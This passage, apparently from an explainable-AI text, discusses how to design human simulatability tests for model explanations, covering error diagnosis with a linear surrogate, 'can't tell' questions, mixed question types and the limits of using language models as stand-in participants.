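Comparing people's answers with the surrogate's output as well as the black box's helps find the cause of a mistake. Suppose people see the linear model and have to give the black box's probability with segment 1 hidden, which is 0.9. Someone who answers 0.7 has read the linear model correctly, so the error comes from the surrogate. Someone who answers 0.5 has probably subtracted the coefficient of 0.4 from the black box's original output, also 0.9. That is a reading error, which a clearer display might prevent.

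The test should include some questions that participants cannot answer from the explanation, with "can't tell" as an option, to catch those who read too much into it, a problem that Xuan and colleagues found. It should also mix question types. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, counterfactual questions took participants about twice as long as forward predictions and were harder to get right.

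Replacing human participants with language models would be cheaper, but the models may not use the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that a model's predictions can stay the same with or without an explanation, because the model relies on what it already knows about the task. A high score may therefore be weak evidence that the explanation helped, unless the same model does worse without it.
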